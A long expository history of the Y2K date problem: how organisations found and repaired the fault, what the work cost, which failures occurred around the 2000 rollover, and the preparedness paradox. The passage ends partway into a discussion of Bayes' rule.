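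Telephone companies and banks appeared best prepared. Telephone companies had tested more than 80% of the public network and expected to have 99% of lines ready by the autumn, and the government had rated 95% of banks, thrifts and credit unions satisfactory. Health care was far behind. According to Gartner, 64% of hospitals, mostly small ones, had no plans to test their repairs, and 90% of doctors' offices were unaware of their exposure.

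The committee wrote that planes would not fall out of the sky, but that some flights and some international trade might suffer. It expected the federal government to spend more than $7.5 billion and still not repair all of its most important systems in time, although it considered a wholesale failure of federal services unlikely. It estimated that a business that lost an essential system would take 3 to 15 days on average to restore it, at a cost of $20,000 to $3.5 million.

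The committee gave the public modest advice, telling people to keep copies of their financial statements, ask their banks what they were doing about Y2K, and check how ready companies were before investing in them. It also repeated, without objection, others' suggestion that people prepare for the rollover as they would for a winter storm.

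## How computers were repaired and what it cost

Most of the forecasts the Senate committee heard depended on how far companies and agencies would get with remediation, the work of finding, repairing or replacing, and testing systems that could mishandle the date. The General Accounting Office (GAO) set out the usual order of work in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies. Its five phases were awareness, assessment, renovation (repair), validation (testing) and implementation (installation). GAO also expected agencies to begin contingency plans during the assessment. At the front of the guide, it quoted Kevin Schick of the Gartner Group, who said the problem was "not rocket science" but was the largest project a computer department had ever taken on.

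### Awareness, inventory and assessment

Awareness meant getting the people who ran an organisation to accept that the fault was their problem. GAO wanted each agency to issue a formal policy, appoint a programme manager and set up a council of executives, because computer staff without that backing might not get money or outside cooperation. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte & Touche's Y2K consulting internationally for several years, cites a British survey of 535 organisations from May 1995. It found that 70% of computer managers were fully aware of the fault, but only 15% of senior managers were. Australia had the same difficulty in 1997, when its National Audit Office questioned 74 federal agencies for *Managing the Year 2000 Problem* and found that most had left the work to their computer units.

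Auditors helped to change this, because a finance director could ignore a memo from the computer department but not a letter from the auditors. By 1997, according to Thomas, most audit firms had written to their clients that they would need proof that critical systems would work in 2000 before they could approve the accounts.

The assessment began with an inventory, which many organisations had never made. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. GAO asked agencies to connect each system to the work it supported, then decide which systems they must convert or replace, which they should, and which could wait. They also had to find out whether they still had the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, because nobody could repair a program without it. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental computer directors from one large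 British group, and none was confident they could rebuild the key systems without adding errors. Programmers had kept undocumented corrected versions in their own directories, then left for better-paid jobs.

The work took longer than the timetable allowed. GAO wanted agencies to finish repairs by mid-1998, but by the end of August 1997 only 12 of the 24 largest had finished assessing their systems. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost. In Australia, fewer than half of the agencies could estimate the cost of the work.

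### Four ways to deal with a two-digit year

The most thorough repair was to expand the year to four digits everywhere, so that 65 became 1965, which permanently removed the ambiguity. But many old files kept each item at a fixed position in the record. If a date filled characters 21 to 26 and an amount of money began at character 27, two extra digits moved the amount to character 29, and a program that still read the amount from character 27 would get the wrong figures. So programmers had to change every program and file that shared the date, including those of suppliers and customers, at about the same time. Where they could not, GAO advised them to build "bridges" to convert dates as data passed between old and new systems. Thomas considers expansion the best method, but it was expensive and needed a lot of testing.

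Windowing was a cheaper repair, in which programmers left the two-digit years in the files and gave the programs a rule for working out the century. With a pivot year of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999.

| Year in the file | Year the program uses |
|---|---|
| 65 | 1965 |
| 99 | 1999 |
| 00 | 2000 |
| 29 | 2029 |
| 30 | 1930 |

In 2000 this program correctly calculates the age of somebody born in 1965 as 2000 − 1965 = 35. In 2030 it reads the current year as 1930 and gets 1930 − 1965 = −35, the same kind of error the repair was meant to prevent. Programs that handle future dates fail sooner. The last payment on a 25-year mortgage granted in 2005 is due in 2030, which the program reads as 1930, 75 years before the loan began. Some dates are wrong from the first day, since the program reads a birth year of 1925 as 2025.

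Connected systems also needed the same pivot. If one company used 30 and its supplier used 20, the company's system would read the year 25 as 2025 and the supplier's would read it as 1925. Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves forward with the current date and so never runs out, but it can change the meaning of old records. A window covering 1920 to 2019 reads 20 as 1920, but a year later, when it covers 1921 to 2020, it reads the same 20 as 2020.

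Many companies replaced the whole system instead, some because they had little choice. Thomas describes a version of the start-up software in personal computers from 1994 and 1995 that reset any date after 1999 to one in 1994, so owners had to replace either the software, which was often awkward, or the machine. Suppliers and consultants liked replacement because it earned them more. Customers tended to ask for new features at the same time, so projects overran, and companies cut testing short when they reached a fixed deadline. Thomas says that hurried or incompetent replacements caused failures. An Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government.

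The crudest method was to set the clock back, for example to 1972, a leap year whose calendar matches that of 2000 day for day. A machine that needed only the day of the week would then work as before. But it would put the wrong year on every record, any system that exchanged dates with it would have to correct for the 28-year difference, and its clock would reach 00 again in 2028. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, most of the fixes abroad were clock rollbacks, which let their owners claim for the time being that they were ready.

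### Failures in January 2020

Nobody knows how many windowed systems are still running. New Scientist reported in January 2020 that an estimated 80% of computers had got past the rollover by windowing, according to a passage anorlunda quoted on a physics forum in *Could Lazy Y2K Fixes Still Haunt Us?*. It is hard to see how anyone could have counted them. The New Scientist article blamed a pivot of 20 for a group of failures that month, though that explanation fits some of them better than others.

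The best-documented case is Splunk, a program that companies use to search the records their computers produce. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* explains that unpatched copies could not recognise a two-digit year after 19 and would give incoming data the wrong date. Users could not correct the dates afterwards and had to patch the program and load the data again. The cause was a pattern that accepted two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1. Splunk's corrected pattern adds only 2, so a copy still using it on 1 January 2030 should fail in the same way.

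A contributor to another forum discussion, *The Millennium Bug*, pointed out that Splunk dates from after 2000, so it was not left over from the 1990s repairs, although it might have used older code. Its programmers had made the same kind of assumption as those who wrote the windowed repairs. The company found the fault in November 2019 and sent out a fix the same week, according to the New Scientist article excerpted in Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020). The article also reports that a wrestling video game, WWE 2K20, stopped working at midnight on 1 January and was running again within 24 hours. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes the article's account of thousands of Polish cash registers that could not print receipts.

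New York's parking meters received the most attention but are the weakest example. The city had about 14,000 of them, and drivers could not pay by card. The city's transport department said that nobody had updated the payment software's end date of 1 January 2020, as Fox 5 Atlanta's *Parking meters fail across New York City due to 2020 software issue* reported. The operator, Parkeon, blamed an anti-fraud setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?*. Ducklin's *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* noted that the city's statement dated the card failure to 2 January, whereas an error that misread the year by a century should have appeared on New Year's Day. Other reports gave 1 January, so the timing is weak evidence, but a forgotten expiry date seems the likelier cause.

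### Testing with the clock set forward

GAO expected testing to take more than a year and more than half of the money. Agencies had to test each program alone, then groups of related programs, then the complete system, and finally the system with real data. GAO added end-to-end tests in a later guide, summarised by The IT Law Wiki. A pension payment, for instance, might pass through an agency, the Treasury and a bank, and could fail at any point where one system passed data to another. GAO warned that formal testing usually found 80 to 90% of the errors in a program, and that the rest appeared when the program was in use.

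In the distinctive Y2K test, engineers copied a system onto a separate machine, set its clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watched what happened. They could then do the same for 29 February 2000. They used a separate machine because a live system with its clock set forward might put false dates into real records or delete files that appeared to have expired.

Chrysler tried the test on its whole Sterling Heights assembly plant in Michigan in mid-1997. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also stopped working, so the company could not have worked out what to pay people. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks on its reactor computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual, and the computers shut the reactor down. Sweden would have lost some electricity, but shutting down is normally the safe response.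 When engineers set the systems of the Millennium Dome in London to 23:55 on 31 December 1999, the error messages after midnight scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

Other kinds of checks also found dangerous faults. The British Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired back at an attacker. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection. Visa found that about 10% of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999 and asked its banks to stop issuing such cards for a while.

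Thomas, who earned his living from the repairs, collected all these cases, mostly from press reports and official bodies, so they are a selection of the most striking finds and do not show how common such faults were. The case of Kraft, the food company, is more useful because he also reports how many controllers it tested. Of 832 industrial controllers, about 10% used dates, and 4% of those had a fault. That is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. Thomas also cites a British government report that gave around 15% as the typical failure rate in manufacturing. Kraft's rate was far lower, though it comes from only one firm. The company still regarded all its controllers as critical, because it would have to destroy any food it could not be sure it had cooked properly.

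One controller fault caused damage before 2000. An aluminium plant's control system worked out the day by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the answer was 0. The program accepted only positive numbers, so it shut the system down, which damaged equipment and delayed production. The account Thomas reprints places the plant in both Western Australia and New Zealand, so some details may be unreliable. The plant's managers warned a sister plant in Tasmania that ran the same software, and its staff overrode the controls by hand before they failed.

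### Installation and contingency plans

Organisations could not install every repaired system at once, so for months repaired and unrepaired systems had to work together. GAO suggested running the old and new versions side by side until staff trusted the new one. It wanted the final tests finished by autumn 1999 to leave time for correcting any problems that appeared in use.

Federal agencies reported rapid progress. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the White House budget office reported that 21% of the major agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999. These figures exclude systems that the agencies had not classed as critical. Many organisations postponed repairs to less important systems, and some chose "fix on failure", which meant repairing a system only if it broke.

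Agencies needed contingency plans even for systems that had passed every test. Joel Willemssen, GAO's director of information resources management, said there was "no 100 percent guarantee" that repair and testing would not leave problems behind (reported in Nextgov's *GAO offers guidelines for contingency plans* (1998)). GAO advised organisations to work out how a failure would affect their business, write a plan for carrying on without the system, and test the plan (summarised in The IT Law Wiki's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*). For example, an agency might prepare to write cheques by hand, or decide what to do if a state office sent no data or sent nonsense. When the Australian auditors surveyed agencies in 1997, few had such plans and few had tested thoroughly.

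### The President's Council and the international centre

An organisation could repair its own systems and still depend on others it knew nothing about. Koskinen's council, formally the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, did much of the work of bringing organisations together. Koskinen oversaw the federal agencies, spoke for the government at home and abroad, and coordinated with state, local and tribal governments. He was also supposed to find a suitable federal role in helping private industry.

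Outside heavily regulated industries such as banking, the government had neither the time nor the means to order companies to make repairs. Koskinen therefore set up more than 20 working groups, each chaired by a federal agency, with trade associations as members. The Department of Energy, for instance, worked with the electricity and gas associations. Industries also began to assess one another, with telephone companies examining power companies and banks examining telephone companies, and some published the results. The Senate committee thought these assessments did much to end companies' habit of looking only at their own systems.

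For the rollover, the Council set up an Information Coordination Center with a staff of about 175 to 200. Each sector, such as finance or water, started with a green rating, and officials reported only incidents that might change it to yellow (caution) or red (significant disruption). The centre had no power to make decisions, but senior officials from many agencies were in the building and could have acted quickly. The centre had started late, and its reporting system had problems during an exercise in December 1999. The Federal Emergency Management Agency assigned about 800 people to the rollover, and emergency managers in all 50 states were also on duty.

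International coordination began later and was looser. The United Nations held its first meeting on Y2K in December 1998, with delegates from about 120 countries. Koskinen later said that probably half of them were not sure why they were there. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that it was created in February 1999, under UN auspices and with World Bank money. It sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries, helped organise 45 regional conferences, and ran a website on which 159 countries reported their status before and after the rollover. Rich countries gave poorer ones more than $100 million for repairs, and the World Bank lent another $169 million.

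According to the Center's report, shared information saved late starters from repeating work that others had done. At first, nobody knew which lifts, telephone exchanges or power stations contained a chip with the fault. By 1999 the early starters had tested most types of equipment and published their results. The Center had helped organise this sharing, so it had reason to praise it, but the cost figures below give its account some support.

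### The disclosure act and the Y2K Act

Fear of lawsuits had made companies reluctant to share what they knew. Congress tried to remove that fear with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, Public Law 105-271, enacted on 19 October 1998. As FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Information & Readiness Disclosure Act* explains, plaintiffs generally could not use a company's readiness disclosure against it in court to prove whether its statements were accurate, except in cases of fraud or bad faith. Firms also received a narrow exemption from antitrust law until July 2001, which made it safer for competitors to pool information.

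The act made it less risky for a company to admit that it was behind. It also made it less risky to publish a carelessly optimistic statement, provided that the company was not acting in bad faith. By the end, according to the committee, nearly every business with a website had a link to a statement on its readiness. Many of them might have published one anyway, since their customers were asking.

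The *Y2K Act* (Public Law 106-37, 20 July 1999) dealt with lawsuits over the failures themselves. The committee's final report gives the law's number as 106-31, probably copied by mistake from the print number of the committee's second report. The act capped punitive damages against small businesses, and against individuals worth less than $500,000, at $250,000 or three times the compensation awarded, whichever was less, unless the plaintiff could prove a specific intent to injure. FindLaw's *White House Signs Y2K Act Limiting Liability* adds that the act generally excluded claims for death or personal injury, claims under securities law, and enforcement by governments.

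Limiting damages for Y2K failures could lead companies to do fewer repairs, because failure would cost them less. In *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act*, Clinton (1999) called the act "extraordinary, time-limited legislation" and said he was signing it in the expectation that firms would continue their remediation. Most large firms had already committed their money with less than six months left before 2000, so the act can't have raised or lowered the amount of repair work much.

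### What the repairs cost

The committee's final report gathers most of the well-known estimates, which are hard to compare.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
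| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | Worldwide | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |

The federal figure is probably the most reliable, because agencies had to report their spending to the budget office and Congress voted $3.35 billion of emergency money for Y2K work. The other figures are largely extrapolations. Thomas puts the worldwide total at $300 billion to $500 billion but says this estimate is not well supported. Scientific American's *Y2What?*, published just after the rollover, gives more than $100 billion for the United States and more than $250 billion for the world.

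The estimates differ partly because some cover one government, some one country and some the world. They also cover different years. International Data Corporation, a market research firm, put American spending at $34 billion for 1999 alone and $134 billion for the whole effort. But differences in coverage do not explain why Gartner's range for the United States runs from 1.5 times to more than twice the Commerce Department's figure. The committee noted that nobody had agreed on a method. One organisation might count only the fees it paid to outside programmers, while another included its own staff's time and every new computer it bought that year. Gartner and International Data Corporation both sold advice to the computer industry and its customers, which is a reason for some caution about their larger totals, but not for dismissing them.

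Many organisations estimated their costs by multiplying the number of lines of program code by a price per line, often $1. In 1996 the usual estimate was $1 to $2 a line, and people expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the price to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Totals based on the early prices would be far too high for code repaired in 1999.

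The falling price also helps explain why countries spent such different amounts. The Center divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many computers it had. Spending ranged from $318 a line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and was about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Late starters paid less for the same work, but they also tended to have simpler systems with fewer connections, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the gap was due to cheaper tools.

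### Spending brought forward and side benefits

Some of the money would have been spent on computers anyway. The Commerce Department said in November 1999 that part of the spending might involve "shifting forward" investments that firms would have made eventually. Neither the department nor the committee said how large that part was, though the committee noted that much of the spending came out of existing computer budgets. If a firm bought a $10 million system in 1999 instead of 2002, paying three years early at 6% interest would cost it about $1.6 million, less whatever it gained from having the better system sooner. Attributing the whole $10 million to the date fault would overstate the cost about sixfold. The $100 billion is therefore better read as the spending people associated with the fault than as the amount the country lost to it.

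The work also had benefits unrelated to dates. Many organisations got their first complete list of the systems they owned, and some shut down duplicates instead of repairing them. Programmers wrote documentation for programs that had never had any. Companies learned which suppliers they could not do without, governments tested their emergency plans, and more boards of directors came to see computers as their own concern. Most of the people who reported these benefits had run or overseen the work, and they did not estimate what the benefits were worth in dollars.

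Thomas says some suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Organisations also gave many contractors access to systems that only trusted staff had used before, which the Senate committee considered a credible security threat.

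## What failed when the date changed

News services and official bodies reported hundreds of computer problems in the first two months of 2000. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed examples from the United States and more than 70 other countries and territories. The committee said that organisations had corrected most of the problems quickly and that none had caused serious disruption. The table gives the main cases, roughly in order of severity, and also includes a hospital error in Sheffield, England, that nobody had noticed when the committee published its report.

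| Failure | Effect | Duration | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome screening, Sheffield | 150 women received wrong results | Over four months | Unrepaired software |
| Boiler pump, Russian far east | 8,900 people lost their heating | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nuclear plant, Ukraine | Power output fell by 45% | Not stated | Not stated |
| US spy satellite ground station | Staff could not process data from one system | A few hours, then about two days at reduced capacity | Faulty repair |
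| Medicare, US health insurance for older people | $50 million of payments arrived late | One day | Date fault in a bank transfer |
| Card payments in US shops | Duplicate charges | Until the shop upgraded its software | Upgrade not installed |
| Seven US nuclear plants | Minor faults in systems unrelated to safety | Short | Not stated |

### Wrong dates, bills and medical equipment

Most failures on the committee's list are much smaller, and many follow from the arithmetic of two-digit years. Thomas mentions a video shop in New York State that billed a customer $91,250 for a film, which is 100 years' rental at $2.50 a day. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because 99 is greater than 00. In Delaware, 800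 slot machines read the date as 1 January 1900 and shut down.

Hospitals in more than a dozen countries reported faults in medical equipment. Usually the machine printed the wrong date and kept working, as several ultrasound machines and blood analysers did in Malaysia. Some machines stopped altogether, including three dialysis machines in Egypt, an X-ray machine in Norway and intensive care equipment in Kandy, Sri Lanka. A device for measuring bone density at a Japanese university miscalculated patients' ages. The committee recorded no injuries from these faults.

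Accounts of the problems at nuclear plants differ. On 1 January Koskinen, the head of the President's Y2K council, counted five American plants with minor problems, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000), and the committee later counted seven. Thomas reports 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee listed no shutdowns in those countries, although the loss of 45% of output in Ukraine could mean that one reactor stopped. Its entries for the four countries add up to about a dozen plants with faults, so Thomas's 15 is probably a count of plants that reported problems.

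### The satellite ground station

The most serious failure that the US government admitted began at 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, which was midnight Greenwich Mean Time. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that a computer system had failed at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the first official account the next day in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). He said the satellites had stayed under control and kept sending data, but ground staff could not process it for two to three hours. They then switched to a backup procedure that covered the most important work.

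The backup started at about half the system's normal capability. Kenneth Bacon, the Department of Defense spokesman, told reporters at a briefing on 13 January that staff had raised it to about 90% over the next two days. The regular system was fully working again late on Sunday 2 January. Some of the data "is lost forever", Hamre said in Aviation Week's *Information lost after satellite system Y2K failure, Pentagon says*. He and Bacon both insisted that the loss was insignificant. Hamre said staff had switched quickly to the backup and it had met all the high-priority military needs, while Bacon said other intelligence systems had continued to work.

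The official times are not quite consistent. On 1 January Hamre said both that staff had lost two to three hours and that the backup had been in place "within minutes". On 4 January, at another Department of Defense briefing, he said that the backup was running by 11:45 p.m., so the interruption could have lasted nearly five hours. Thomas gives two and a half hours, followed by several days with only a little data from five satellites. Bacon rejected press reports of a longer outage, but the department kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check.

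The repair caused the failure. The system ran continuously, and testing the whole repair would have meant stopping it, so engineers tested the repair in sections. Each section worked, but two were incompatible when the system used them together. Intelligence officials also told Inside the Pentagon, a defence newsletter, that a failed patch was to blame. Aviation Week's *Y2K Knocks Out* attributed the failure to a mix of computers dating back to the 1970s. Both explanations may be right, since old equipment is harder to patch, though Bacon described the system as highly reliable.

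A reporter asked Bacon why the department had not stopped this system for a proper test, since it had so many others to rely on. He replied that officials had expected the repair to work and preferred to keep the data coming in. This answer is weak, because if the other systems were good enough to make an unplanned outage on New Year's Eve insignificant, they could have covered a planned one on a quieter day.

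### The screening error in Sheffield

The worst documented harm came from software that the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield had failed to protect against the date fault. The hospital analysed blood tests from pregnant women at nine hospitals to estimate their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The software combined the blood results with the mother's age, her weight and the length of the pregnancy, and from 4 January 2000 it calculated the age wrongly. The chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the error made some estimates far too low.

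The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported that by 24 May the hospital had given wrong results to 150 of about 4,000 women. Most of them were over 35, and the hospital had told them they were at low risk when they were at high risk. Four women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. An earlier article, The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, put the number of women at 154 and reported that no other British hospital used the software for this purpose.

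An inquiry overseen by Lindsey Davies, the regional director of public health, blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well for years. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd but assumed that the mix of women being tested had changed. If the program had stopped working on 4 January, it would have caused much less harm, because somebody would have had to repair it that week.

The Independent reported that a routine audit found the error, but Thomas says a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The dates make his version unlikely. The hospitals screened women between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so even a woman screened at 18 weeks on 4 January would have been only 38 weeks pregnant on 24 May. Almost none of the affected babies had been born by then.

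### Repairs that caused failures

The Sheffield error occurred because nobody had repaired the software, while the satellite failed because a repair broke a ground station system that had been working. The failures on the committee's list divide the same way.

Several of the unrepaired systems needed only an upgrade that the supplier had already released. Shops that had not installed a free update to the card payment program CyberCash charged customers more than once, in some cases every day until they installed it. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts for a similar reason. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings because nobody had installed the supplier's upgrades.

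The repairs themselves caused at least as much inconvenience in some places. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended as Y2K fixes to a new billing system for water, sewerage and rubbish collection filled the bills with wrong and unrelated data, and 20,000 customers received correct bills a month late. In Milwaukee, the telephone company Ameritech updated its directory software for 2000 and introduced so many errors into the government listings that it agreed to reprint that section and deliver it by hand. According to Thomas, a last-minute attempt at a fix delayed flights along the US East Coast, and a precaution that went wrong took down the Pentagon's public website. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the 911 emergency system broke down during Y2K testing on 29 December 1999.

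Repair costs could also hurt companies. Lamonts Apparel, which ran 38 department stores in the Pacific Northwest, filed for bankruptcy protection after spending $10 million on new tills and other equipment. It blamed both this expense and slow sales.

These cases are part of the harm Y2K caused, but they are poor evidence of what the date fault would have done by itself. An organisation that had not repaired its computers would have avoided them, although it might have had worse problems. The satellite system is the hardest to judge, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what the unrepaired version would have done at midnight.

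### Failures before the rollover

Many failures came years before 2000, in programs that dealt with future dates or very old people. In the late 1980s, by one account, the stock control system at Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, rejected a delivery of tinned meat with an expiry date in 2000 because it read the date as 1900. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join an infant class. She was born in 1888, and subtracting 88 from 92 gave her age as 4. An insurer sent out renewal notices for cover running from 1996 to 1900.

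A larger failure came days before the rollover, when card terminals made by Racal and supplied by HSBC began to reject valid cards. The terminals looked four working days ahead when they processed a payment, so they reached dates in 2000 in late December 1999. The fault delayed thousands of retailers and customers across Britain, and the retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales.

Cap Gemini's surveys showed date failures becoming more common among large American companies by early 1998, and the President's Council later cited a finding that over 70% of companies had run into Y2K faults before the rollover. Those faults could have been anything from a wrong date on a screen to a payroll that would not run, so the figure is better evidence that faults were common than that they were dangerous.

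Failures also continued after January. The Gartner Group had predicted that only some would occur at the rollover and that problems would peak in mid-2000, with some lasting into 2003. The committee expected minor nuisances throughout 2000, mostly from unrepaired programs that ran only at the end of a quarter or year. A count of New Year's Day failures therefore leaves out many others. Because the failures were spread over years, however, organisations could deal with many of them one at a time.

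### Did failures spread?

The committee described only one incident on its list as "cascading", the failure of the Pakistani electric power authority's transmission lines at Multan, Faisalabad, Tarbela and Mangla. The committee gave no date, duration or cause. Power lines can fail one after another without any computer fault, because when one fails the others must carry its load and may overload. Even if the date fault started the sequence, the committee recorded no effects outside the power network.

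A few failures affected other organisations or systems. The committee reported that Highland Bank in Chicago had trouble processing payment files for a Medicare contractor covering four states, which probably caused the one-day delay to the $50 million. At 4 a.m. on 1 January, the systems that measure runway visibility at British airfields ran a routine check with a master computer, detected that the dates did not match, and shut down. Thomas, who had audited the air traffic service's Y2K programme, says this was never dangerous because the weather was fine and nobody was flying. He also reports that a pumping station at Yumurtalik in Turkey shut down and cut off oil supplies to Istanbul, but the committee's entries for Turkey do not include this failure.

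None of these incidents resembled the sequence the committee feared in 1998, in which power cuts would stop telephones, then banks, then suppliers. Thomas thinks that systems were less interdependent than people had feared, and that the largest companies in the main supply chains had repaired their own systems and their connections with others. The International Y2K Cooperation Center similarly concluded that infrastructure was connected but also resilient.

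### Why the count is uncertain

Organisations had no reason to publicise their failures. Most could repair a fault and carry on without telling anybody, and the committee thought that only a small fraction of failures would become public. The Center also believed that there had been many more failures than it knew of.

Governments were no more forthcoming. On the Center's website, 32 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Norway and Great Britain, reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported some in many of them. The committee's list has nine entries for the United Kingdom. Some governments may have reasonably considered a broken till or a misdated form too trivial to report, so "no incidents" cannot be taken literally.

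Even a failure as serious as the satellite one could easily have stayed secret. At 9:30 p.m. on 31 December, two and a half hours after it began, Rear Admiral Robert Willard told reporters that there had been no problems, because nobody had yet told him of any. CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky* reported that officials gave such assurances repeatedly that night. Hamre later said that the Pentagon had never before reported a fault in one of these systems and did so only because it had promised openness about Y2K. Outsiders could not see this failure, whereas customers usually notice large failures, which makes them harder to hide than small ones. In Sheffield, even the staff did not recognise the error for months.

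The list also overcounts incidents. The committee compiled it from news services and other sources that it considered reliable, but could not verify each incident or be sure that the date fault was responsible. The list includes a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a three-hour loss of long-distance telephone service in Montana, with no cause given for either. Power and telephone services sometimes fail on ordinary days, and in January 2000 people were more likely to blame the date change. Some incidents also appear twice. Korea has entries under both "Republic of Korea" and "South Korea", and both sets include a loss of heating in an apartment building and trouble at an aluminium plant.

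Surveys could in principle have given a better total, because they also include firms that had no reason to come forward. The committee stated that surveys showed computer failures at about 5% of private firms in the United Kingdom. It also stated that more than 15% of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems, without saying whether this figure came from a survey. It did not give the source, the number of firms or the questions behind either figure, so the two figures may differ only because the sources counted different things as faults. At the UK rate, 5,000 of every 100,000 firms would have had failures. If that rate is even roughly right, the committee's list contains only a tiny part of what went wrong, mostly incidents that a journalist or an official happened to hear about.

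## The preparedness paradox and what a quiet outcome can prove

The rollover was quiet compared with what the Senate committee had feared. The preparedness paradox is the tendency to think a danger was small when preparation kept the harm small. As a result, the better people prepare, the harder it is to justify the preparation afterward.

According to the preparedness paradox, a quiet outcome is weak evidence about the size of a danger that people prepared for well, yet people still conclude that the danger was small. The first claim holds up well, within limits that people who cite the paradox often ignore. The evidence for the second is more mixed than the popularity of the idea suggests.

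### Where the term comes from

In July 1949 General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, spoke of a "preparedness paradox" at a congressional hearing on a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay. He meant that a country needed a ready army but could bankrupt itself paying for one. He was not describing how people judge a danger afterwards.

Other writers have used the phrase for other problems. In 2014 two terrorism researchers applied it to officials who needed to prepare the public for a chemical or nuclear attack but did not trust it to cope. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger used it for a survey of aerospace and defence executives. Almost two thirds felt well prepared for geopolitical changes they could do nothing about, but the executives felt less ready for new technology, which they could influence.

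The present meaning spread in the spring of 2020, when people who had stayed at home to slow COVID-19 began to ask whether they had needed to. The idea went by several names. *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*, in Maclean's, warned that success against the virus would make it harder to act on climate change, and quoted Emilie Mazzacurati, who ran a climate risk data firm, as saying "if you do things right, it means you're never proven right". Boudry's *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* pointed out that prophets of doom normally hope to be wrong.

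*The prevention paradox* (Munshi, 2020) uses vaccines as its example. Darrell Hudson, a public health researcher, told Munshi that most people have never met anyone with polio, so they start to ask why they need the vaccine. The danger of polio is easier to demonstrate than the danger of Y2K, because doctors recorded what the disease did before there was a vaccine. There had been no earlier rollover to show what would happen if the computers weren't repaired.

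Juliette Kayyem, a former Department of Homeland Security official, did much to link the term "preparedness paradox" to Y2K. In an NPR interview, *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), she called Y2K the best example of the paradox and said that people wrongly remember the repairs as an overreaction. She discussed it again in the podcast *Juliette Kayyem on Dealing with Disasters* (Patja, Priess and Kayyem, 2023).

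### Three ideas that people confuse with it

Munshi's title is also the name of an older idea in epidemiology. In 1981 Geoffrey Rose described a "prevention paradox" in which most cases of a disease come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose 5,000 people in a town of 100,000 have a 10% chance of falling ill and the other 95,000 have a 1% chance. The high-risk group will produce 500 cases and everybody else 950. Rose's example was Down's syndrome, where older mothers have a higher risk but younger mothers have more of the affected babies because they have more babies overall. His paradox concerns whom to treat, and it would hold even if everyone judged the danger correctly.

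A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that prompts people to prevent what it predicts. The preparedness paradox concerns what people conclude afterwards. Y2K may involve both, but they have different implications for the people who gave the warnings. Louis Marcoccia told the Senate committee flatly that utilities would fail and cause major disruptions. If his warning helped to prevent the failures, it did some good, but his prediction was still wrong. Bennett said the grid would fail without more work, and the quiet rollover did not refute this conditional forecast because the work went ahead.

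Levees, the banks that hold back rivers, can give people a false sense of security. After years without a flood, residents come to think of the land as flood-free and build houses on it, so a flood that does go over the levee destroys more than it would have without the houses there. These residents trust the levee too much, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake in the preparedness paradox, where people see no floods and wonder why the town paid for a levee. The same quiet decades can lead to both mistakes, even in the same town.

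### What a quiet outcome tells us

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a probability when new evidence arrives. To use it here, we need three numbers: how likely it seemed beforehand that the danger was severe, how likely a quiet outcome was if the danger was severe, and how likely a quiet outcome was if the danger was mild. The rule is:

P(severe, given quiet) = P(severe) × P(quiet if severe) ÷ [P(severe) × P(quiet if severe) + P(mild) × P(quiet if mild)]

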